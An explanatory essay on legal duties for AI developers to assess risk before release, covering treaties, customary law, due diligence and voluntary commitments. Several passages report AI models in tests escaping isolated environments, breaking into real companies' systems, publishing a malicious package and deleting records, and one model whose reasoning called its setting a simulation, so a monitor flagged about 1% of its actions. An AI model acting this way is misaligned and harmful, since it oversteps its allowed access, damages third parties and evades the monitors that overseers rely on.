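# Legal duties on AI developers to assess risk before release, in the absence of a treaty

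## What a binding duty to assess risk before release consists of

In a pre-release risk assessment, the developer of an AI model examines and documents what harm the model could cause and whether its safeguards are sufficient, before making it available to anyone else. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the businesses or people who use it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

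The leading developers already test their models before release and publish part of what they find, but no treaty in force obliges them to do so. Any such duty would have to come from the unwritten international law that binds states, companies' public promises, statutes, the law of negligence, or contracts. A duty from any of these sources is binding when someone has the right to seek a legal consequence for its breach, such as a fine, damages or a court order.

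### The parts of an assessment

An assessment usually begins with capability tests. The developer, or a contractor, measures how well the model performs tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Cybersecurity tests commonly take the form of capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine in a fictional company's network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added tests in which the model searches for unknown software flaws. It runs them without the safeguards on its public models to measure what the underlying model can do.

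A test score means little until someone has decided how to respond to it, so developers set thresholds in advance. These are levels of capability at which the company commits itself to strengthening safeguards or delaying release. Developers write the thresholds into a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does with the results.

Safeguards need their own tests, because one that should work in theory can fail against the model it is meant to contain. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic replayed the record of an exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems, and checked whether an existing monitor would have flagged the model's actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of them. The model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor,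 itself an AI model, relied on that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic ran this check after the incident, but the purpose of a risk assessment is to run such checks beforehand.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and in what form. The same document describes one such decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but the company released it because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

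The last part of the duty is to keep a written record of the assessment, so that someone else can check the reasoning. For example, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim.

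### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law on AI risk may require a developer to assess the risk, disclose the assessment, act on it, or obtain permission. The term "mandatory safety testing" doesn't cover all of these duties, though people often use it as if it did.

A bare duty to assess is the narrowest. A developer could satisfy it by testing a model thoroughly, then releasing it without disclosing or acting on alarming results. A duty to disclose gives the public or an authority access to information about testing, but it can exist without a duty to assess. For example, a rule that companies must publish whatever testing they have done doesn't require them to do any. METR's criticism shows both the use and the limit of disclosure. Readers learned that an argument was weak, but disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to fix the argument or hold back the model.

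A duty to act goes further than a duty to assess by tying the findings to a consequence, such as stronger safeguards, a narrower release or no release. In the case of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have met a duty to assess once it had compared the two versions. Under a duty to act, it would also have had to consider whether a small drop in the scores called for a different choice. Under a duty to obtain permission, a public authority makes the choice, as it does with new medicines, and the developer may not release the model unless the authority approves it. The American statutes on frontier models and the EU's AI Act combine these duties in different ways, so it helps to check which duty each provision imposes.

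### Five questions for any source of law

Which duty a provision imposes is only part of what one needs to know about it. Five questions together show what a legal source contributes:

1. Whom does it bind? It may be a state, the developer, a business that builds on the model, or a contractor that tests it.
2. What triggers the duty? Candidates include the start of training, the developer's own internal use, a test, release, and a major modification.
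3. What does it require? This is where the four duties belong.
4. By what standard does it judge performance? A rule may demand a fixed outcome, reasonable care, or every precaution that is feasible.
5. Who can enforce it? A regulator, an injured person, the other party to a contract and another state all have different powers, and sometimes nobody has any.

A source can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth. Examples include a detailed promise that no one can enforce and a strict statute that applies only after harm has occurred.

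### Why the trigger matters

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios adds that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before deployment. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that one of its models involved was an internal research prototype it never meant to release, which is legally significant.

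The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into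 third parties' systems in January, months before anyone noticed.

A duty to assess risk only before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during development, and it does not cover a model that is never released. Even if a statute had required every developer to complete such an assessment, and all had complied, the assessment for the early version of Opus 4.6 would not yet have been due when the harm occurred, because the model was unfinished. OpenAI's prototype would never have required one.

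These tests were part of the risk assessment. Anthropic describes them as evaluations that it regularly runs before release, and a duty to assess would give developers a reason to run more of them. A law that requires the tests without specifying how to contain them may increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

An earlier trigger, such as the developer's first internal use of a model or first test without safeguards, is the obvious fix, but the developer knows least about the model at that stage. Anthropic said in July that safety testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". An early duty therefore cannot sensibly require a full account of the model's capabilities, but it can require the developer to answer the simpler question of what the model will be able to reach if it misbehaves. The precautions that Anthropic says it missed are of this kind.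 Checking every route to the internet before the exercises began and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

The incidents are also relevant to who the duty should bind. Anthropic's partner built the faulty environments. In a separate case in July, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A duty that binds only developers, and only until release, would not cover that case, both because the tester was a public body and because at least one of the models was already on the market.

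### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

Lawyers distinguish between an obligation of conduct, which requires a person to make a proper effort, and an obligation of result, which requires a particular outcome. A surgeon normally owes the patient competent surgery, whether or not the patient recovers, which is an obligation of conduct. A seller who has promised delivery by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the goods arrive on Monday, however hard the seller worked. To prove a breach, a claimant only has to show that the outcome did not occur if the obligation is one of result, but must show that the effort fell short of a standard if it is one of conduct, so someone has to establish what the standard was.

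A duty to assess risk combines an obligation of result with an obligation of conduct. The developer must have a written assessment by the day of release, which is an obligation of result that a regulator can check quickly. The quality of that assessment falls under the obligation of conduct, because nobody can promise to find every danger in a model. A law that required developers to find every danger would in effect forbid release or make them liable for harm however careful they had been.

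Anthropic's incidents show how hard it can be to judge a developer's conduct. The company did audit its models, but it concedes that the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. A court could go either way on whether that omission was careless. No one yet knows how to build tests that reliably surface every failure, but Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour, reckless pursuit of a task and self-serving reading of evidence, in documents on earlier models. The open internet connection looks like a much easier case, because the precaution was ordinary and would have taken little effort. The company's own explanation also changed. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, and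 by September it held that the models' behaviour had been misaligned as well. A court judging conduct would have to consider only what the developer could have known at the time.

### Why there is no treaty to rely on

One international agreement comes close to imposing a binding duty to assess risk before release. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16, as written, provides for pre-release assessment. It obliges each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. Those measures must include documentation of the risks and must require, "where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems before making them available for first use".

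But the convention binds states, which must apply it to their own authorities and to private actors working on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 requires a state to "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this choice to the negotiations. The first public draft, of June 2022, covered both public and private actors' AI activities, but the draft of July 2023 dropped that language. The official explanatory report adds that voluntary measures may be enough, so a state could comply without legally requiring any developer to test its systems.

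Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, since a state that did nothing about private developers would be in breach. But the declarations by parties and signatories show how wide the choice of approach is. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. For a developer selling in the EU, the operative duty therefore comes from the AI Act.

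The convention is better than one might expect on when the duty applies. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, but not if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model breaks into a live database of personal records would arguably be covered. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.

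The standard is less clear. The explanatory report calls the duty to protect human rights an obligation of result. Stoyanova objects that this cannot be right if the result is the prevention of harm, because harm occurs all the time, and whether a state has breached human-rights law depends on what it knew, whether it could have prevented the harm and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. If the result is only that some regulation exists, the label is correct but gives a state almost no guidance on what the regulation must contain. Her reading is more convincing, and it leaves governments wide discretion.

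The convention's enforcement is weak. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, and each party sets up its own oversight body. The convention creates no international court where an injured person could bring a claim.

The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not count towards the required three because the EU is not a member state. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed but not ratified, and China had not signed. Because of the three-month waiting period, even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would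 bring the convention into force no earlier than April 2027.

In the meantime, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose (*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2026). This obligation restrains governments but gives nobody a claim against a company that releases an untested model.

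## Customary international law and what it asks of states

A state that has joined no treaty on AI still has duties under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The most relevant rule requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. Since 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, has held that this care includes assessing certain industrial projects before they begin. Whether the rule also covers frontier models is unsettled. If it does, the United States and China already owe other states a duty to make sure their developers assess risk.

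### How to prove a custom

A state that relies on a custom has to show what the Statute of the International Court of Justice calls "a general practice accepted as law". Practice includes the laws states pass, the positions they take in official statements and sometimes their deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be unanimous. Acceptance as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. Most governments greet a visiting head of state with a guard of honour, for example, but this is not customary law because they don't believe they are legally required to do it.

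Acceptance is often harder to prove than practice. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to divide the seabed along a line equidistant from the coasts. The court considered about fifteen such boundaries but rejected the argument, because nothing showed that the states concerned had felt legally bound to use the method.

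These requirements exclude the most obvious evidence about AI, the testing that leading developers do before release, because what companies do is not state practice. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, concluded in 2018 that private conduct matters only indirectly, when it helps to show what states do. The industry's testing therefore cannot create a custom by itself, however uniform it becomes. In addition, a state that objects openly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it. Few governments host frontier developers, so a handful of objections could exempt the states where those developers are based.

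A claimant has less to prove if a general rule already exists and only the facts are new. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the established law of war applied to nuclear weapons, although much of that law predated them. A claimant who argues for a new rule that states must make AI developers assess risk would have to show a body of state practice that barely exists. A claimant who relies on the existing rule about harm across borders would instead have to show that it covers AI.

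### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The rule took shape in a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and forests. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed controls on its emissions. Trail Smelter supports the argument about AI because the polluter was a private company. It gives less support for a duty to assess risk in advance, since the fumes had been doing visible damage for years.

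The Corfu Channel case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania, which kept a close watch on the channel, must have known they were there and should have warned shipping. It relied on the rule that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives two conditions for this duty. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The first condition makes Corfu Channel an awkward basis for a duty to investigate, because a government that has never looked into a risk can often truthfully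 say that it did not know.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities require the state where an activity takes place to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk (article 3). This is an obligation of conduct, so harm alone does not put a state in breach. Under article 7, any decision to authorise such an activity must be based on an assessment of the harm it could do across the border. The articles also define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from frontier models.

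Applied to AI, this scheme would amount to a licensing system with a compulsory assessment. But the articles never became a treaty, and they bind states only where they match custom. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit the Commission chose to exclude effects such as those of one country's monetary policy on another.

The International Court of Justice recognised a customary duty to assess in Pulp Mills (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that states now accept environmental impact assessment so widely that general international law requires one when a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The state must ensure the assessment is done before the project goes ahead, and must then monitor operators, including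 private ones. But the court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, so a state can comply with a fairly limited one. Argentina proved that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate under the two countries' river treaty, but did not prove that the completed mill had polluted the river unlawfully.

In 2015, in joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court applied the duty against Costa Rica, which had built a road for more than 100 kilometres beside Nicaragua's San Juan River without first completing the assessment. Costa Rica pleaded an emergency and produced studies that it had carried out after construction began, but the court held that these could not make up for the missing assessment. A state must first find out whether a project carries a risk of significant harm across the border and, if it does, complete a full assessment before starting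 work.

Costa Rica breached its duty to assess the road's risks even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm. The breach is complete once a project starts without the required assessment, even if nothing goes wrong. Nicaragua obtained only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully, and no compensation. In the companion case, about Nicaragua's dredging of the same river, the court found no risk of significant harm and so no duty to carry out a full assessment.

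### What the climate opinion added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and other courts give them weight as statements of the law. This one is the court's fullest account of due diligence, the standard that requires a state to take the measures reasonably available to it.

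Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current study of due diligence, summarises the test in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025). Its requirements depend on the circumstances and can change over time. A state has to adopt appropriate measures in light of scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and standards, and its own capabilities, and enforce them with some vigilance. Whether it has done enough is an objective question, so a government's sincere belief that it was being careful is no defence.

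The court called the standard "stringent", as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had done in its climate opinion a year earlier. Ridings points out that neither explained what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. On precaution, the court held that a state may not use incomplete science as a reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage. It used precaution to interpret states' existing duties and did not declare it a separate rule of custom. It also confirmed that the duty to carry out impact assessments is customary and covers harm to the climate, and it again left states latitude over the form of the assessments.

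For AI, the most useful part of the opinion concerns private companies. The court held that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so nobody has to show that the company acted on the state's behalf. If technological information helps to set the standard, a reasonable government should expect more from developers as methods of testing models improve. But the court was dealing with a danger on which governments had endorsed decades of scientific assessments. Nothing comparable exists for the risks of frontier models, so it is hard to say how strict the standard would be.

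### Whether the duty reaches AI

The case for including AI starts with the generality of the old rule. Its early applications shared only the fact that something on one state's territory injured another state. A government has power over the developers and data centres on its soil, and it can require assessments by statute, which is how a state would normally meet the duty. Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in July 2026, governments can hardly say they were unaware that models under test can break into outsiders' computers. Ridings's 2024 outline of the Commission's topic, published by the United Nations, already lists the development of AI among the newer fields in which due diligence is relevant.

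How well the customary rule fits AI depends on the harm. If a model helped someone release a pathogen or disable another country's power grid, the harm would be physical and clearly significant. Theft of data from a foreign company is a harder case, and mass distribution of misleading political messages is harder still. A claimant would also have to connect the harm to a state. This is harder for an open-weight model than for a pulp mill, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. The developer's home state would argue that the harmful activity took place in the user's country. Tying the duty to release partly addresses this argument, because the home state had control at that moment and lost it soon afterwards.

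Even if the duty to prevent harm extends to AI, the duty to assess risk may not. Every judgment that required an assessment concerned the environment, and in Pulp Mills the court referred specifically to industrial activity. Yet in the road case the court derived the assessment from due diligence itself. That reasoning applies quite naturally to AI, because a government cannot choose sensible precautions against a risk that nobody has examined. Custom probably already supports some inquiry into AI systems that could cause serious physical harm abroad, but sets very few requirements for what the inquiry must contain.

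Unlike a private developer, a public body that tests models acts as part of the state. When the British government's AI Security Institute runs an exercise and its agents act against real organisations, the conduct is the United Kingdom's own. If that conduct violated another state's rights, the injured state would not have to argue that Britain had failed to supervise a private developer.

### The dispute over due diligence in cyberspace

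Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether a similar duty applies to cyber operations, and that dispute is the nearest precedent for AI. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. As UNIDIR notes, the group presented this as a voluntary norm. Some states maintain that it is also binding law.

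The Netherlands treats due diligence as an obligation in its own right, breach of which can be an internationally wrongful act. Japan and the African Union have also described it as an obligation. They argue that existing rules apply to new facts. On this view, the rule in Corfu Channel covers all of a state's territory, including the servers on it, and anyone who wants to exempt servers should have to justify the exemption. Nor did the 2015 norm weaken the duty, because a voluntary commitment can exist alongside a legal duty with the same content.

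The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom reached a similar conclusion about cyberspace, reasoning that if states chose to call the norm non-binding, they had not accepted it as law. Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts. These governments have practical reasons for caution, since a binding duty could make a state answerable for every botnet that runs through its networks and could push it towards surveillance of private traffic.

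The argument that the old rule is general seems stronger in principle, since the court has never limited Corfu Channel to particular technologies. But custom depends on what states accept, and the United States, which hosts most of the leading Western developers, has put its objection on record. If a rule emerges anyway, the United States could claim to be a persistent objector. Further talks have not settled the matter. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that delegates to the new UN forum on the security of information technology broadly agreed that existing international law applies to cyberspace and asked for more discussion of how it applies.

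The content of the cyber norm is also a poor match for assessment before release. UNIDIR says that a second UN expert report, from 2021, tied the norm to cases in which a state is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. The state should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. So even if supporters of a binding rule prevailed, states would have only a duty to respond. A government would have to act on a report that a model was attacking foreign systems, but would not be required to have the model examined beforehand.

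### The International Law Commission's unfinished study

The International Law Commission could clarify much of this. It took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, with Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports. *Due diligence in international law*, the Commission's official guide to the topic, describes her first report, from 2026, as an introduction that reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and lists the questions to examine. According to UNIDIR, she acknowledges in the report that the legal character of due diligence is uncertain, and proposes to look for elements common to different fields, possibly including information technology.

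If due diligence is an obligation in its own right, an injured state can invoke it against any serious harm to its rights, including harm from AI, but if it is only a standard for judging how well a state performed some other duty, the injured state must first identify that duty. Ridings (2026), in the lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, observes that scholars have moved over recent decades from the first view to the second. Ridings also considers whether the climate opinion has revived the possibility of a general customary duty not to harm other states.

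Members of the Commission debated the report in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned against using environmental law as the template for all other fields, although it has the most developed body of practice. He thought the Commission should first compare fields and establish which elements they share. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, began a similar comparison for the International Law Association, a scholarly body, but Oyarzábal says the association discontinued the study group for lack of a workable method.

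Oyarzábal suggested treating a broad rule against allowing harmful activities as the foundation. The principle of prevention would be the environmental version of that rule, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of impact assessment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance. This arrangement would leave AI under the broad rule, without the assessment requirement. Several states took a wider view in the climate proceedings, arguing that due diligence extends beyond the environment and has no threshold of significance.

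His remarks on knowledge give more support to the argument for a duty on AI. Due diligence has long included the vigilance expected of a good government, so a state may be at fault over a danger it did not know about but should have. Better technical means raise the level of vigilance expected. A government with its own institute for testing models would struggle to plead ignorance of a danger the institute could easily have found.

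How private companies fit into this work is unsettled. Ridings has confined the study to the duties of states, but Oyarzábal doubts that these can be clearly separated from the duties of companies. Human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, and he wants the Commission to work out what kind of obligation that is. This will take time, since governments began debating the Commission's annual report on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026), and the Commission has yet to propose any rules on the topic.

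### The argument from precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle's best-known formulation, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns the environment, but treaties have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The paper concludes that it is now a general principle of international law and that it fits the risk of extinction from AI, whose existence scientists dispute.

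In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal connected precaution to due diligence. It held that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must act where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient, and that disregarding such indications would breach the duty of due diligence.

The rest of the argument relies on the right to life, and human rights bodies can hear complaints that a state has violated it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, including private ones. Druzin and colleagues conclude from these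 authorities that states have a continuing duty to assess the risks of AI and to establish a legal framework for it.

The precautionary principle is the weakest basis in customary law for a duty to assess risk. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and the seabed chamber described only a trend in that direction. Some scholars confine it to the environment. Others think it helps a state defend restrictions on a risky product against a trade complaint, but does not oblige the state to impose them. Druzin and colleagues report these limits fairly. They would like developers to have to prove that a model is safe before they sell it, but concede that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in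 this way in Pulp Mills.

State practice on AI is also thin. The article itself notes that existing laws do not address extinction, that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. Several jurisdictions have since legislated on frontier models, but these few recent statutes do not amount to a general practice, and little suggests that legislators thought international law required them. Calling precaution a general principle avoids part of this difficulty, because a general principle does not depend on practice in the same way as custom. However, it still needs broad recognition by states, and whether precaution has that recognition is disputed.

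The human rights cases offer less support than they appear to. The European court's leading case on dangerous activities involved a familiar hazard with a known remedy. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, about two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

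Critics also object that precaution gives up guaranteed benefits because of speculative fears. The article argues in reply that the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, and that Cass Sunstein, the principle's most influential critic, accepts a role for it when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. This reply supports a duty to assess much better than it supports a ban, because an assessment costs little compared with training a frontier model and reduces the uncertainty that the two sides are arguing about. The UN human rights office has also told states that they should use systematic due diligence to prevent, assess and remedy the risks of AI, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, but this recommendation is not binding.

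### Who could bring a claim

A state injured by another state's lack of care can demand that the other state stop and make reparation. It can also respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes that state. The International Court of Justice can rule on the dispute only if the other state consents. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China has given none, so a case against either over an untested model would almost certainly never begin.

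Individuals have little more recourse. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the covenant. The European Court of Human Rights can hear claims against its own member states, but in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024) it rejected complaints by young people in Portugal against other countries over their emissions, because the young people were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of cross-border harm, but its judgments do not bind the United States, which never accepted its jurisdiction.

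### Whether custom can bind a company directly

All these duties fall on states. Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not currently oblige private developers to take precautions against catastrophic risk. A claimant might still ask a national court to apply customary international law directly to a company, and courts in Canada and the United States have considered such claims.

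In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers sued a Canadian mining company, alleging forced labour, slavery and torture at a mine in Eritrea that it partly owned. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss, before trial, the claims based on customary international law. The Supreme Court of Canada refused by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that custom automatically forms part of Canadian common law, and that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies were immune from it. Claimants can meet that test easily, and the court decided only that the claims could go to trial. The parties settled later that year, so no court ruled on whether Nevsun was liable.

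Claimants in American courts have relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), where the plaintiffs accused a Jordanian bank of helping to finance terrorist attacks, the Supreme Court held by five to four that they may not use the statute against foreign companies. The majority was mainly concerned that such suits cause friction with other governments, a matter it preferred to leave to Congress. It did not decide whether international law itself makes companies liable. *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) concerned American companies that bought cocoa from farms using child slavery. The court dismissed the case because the relevant conduct took place abroad, but five justices indicated in separate opinions that domestic companies have no special immunity. On that view, an American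 developer would be easier to sue under the statute than a Chinese or French one.

The larger obstacle is the content of the rule. The Canadian case concerned slavery and torture, which custom forbids in terms that can apply to anyone. The duty to prevent harm across borders requires a state to legislate, license and supervise, which a company cannot do. American courts also require a norm to be about as specific and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century prohibition of piracy. A duty to assess a frontier model before release falls far short of that standard, because governments dispute whether it exists and the International Court of Justice leaves its content to national law.

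## Voluntary commitments and how they acquire legal force

Customary law may oblige states to look into the risks of AI, but it specifies little about what an assessment must contain. Developers' public promises are much more detailed, but they are soft law, a term for written commitments, codes and standards that are not themselves legally enforceable. These promises can still have legal consequences, because the law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers or investors and a few statutes require a developer to follow its own published policy.

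### What developers have promised

Companies made their fullest promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to check whether its models have reached them. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to explain publicly any later change of approach.

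On paper, this combines duties to assess, disclose and act. The standard is the weak point, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

The G7 governments had issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. Under the code, developers should test their models at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", with help from independent outsiders. The risks to cover include assistance with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Developers should also publish details of their safety evaluations for every significant release. The code is better than the Seoul text on containment because it calls for testing in secure environments, unlike those used in Anthropic's faulty hacking exercises.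 But it is only guidance, which organisations may endorse and should apply in proportion to the risks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) for organisations of every kind. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The framework recommends that an organisation show before deployment that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and then decide whether to go ahead. NIST does not prescribe that tolerance. Legislators have nevertheless given the framework some legal weight. A Texas statute of 2025, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance.

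Developers' own safety frameworks turn these general promises into company policy, usually by tying specific safeguards to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty companies that eventually joined the Seoul commitments and twelve that have published a framework.

### How far developers have kept their promises

Outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a company, so researchers have mostly measured what developers publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. These included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The scores came from 30 yes-or-no questions about the commitments, answered using evidence that the companies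 themselves had released by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%.

A score of zero meant only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence of compliance. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. The scores therefore understate compliance, but they show how little an outsider could prove before a court or regulator ordered a company to hand over documents.

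The frameworks also leave much undecided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 51%. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" for significant steps such as pausing development. The criteria are demanding for a young field. They assess the frameworks' wording rather than the companies' conduct, but the wording is what matters if someone later tries to enforce a framework.

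The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers up to June 2026. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. On risk assessment alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and four companies failed. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the grades are averages of personal judgements, but some of the findings are matters of record. Z.ai, which joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline, and the only consequence was a poor grade.

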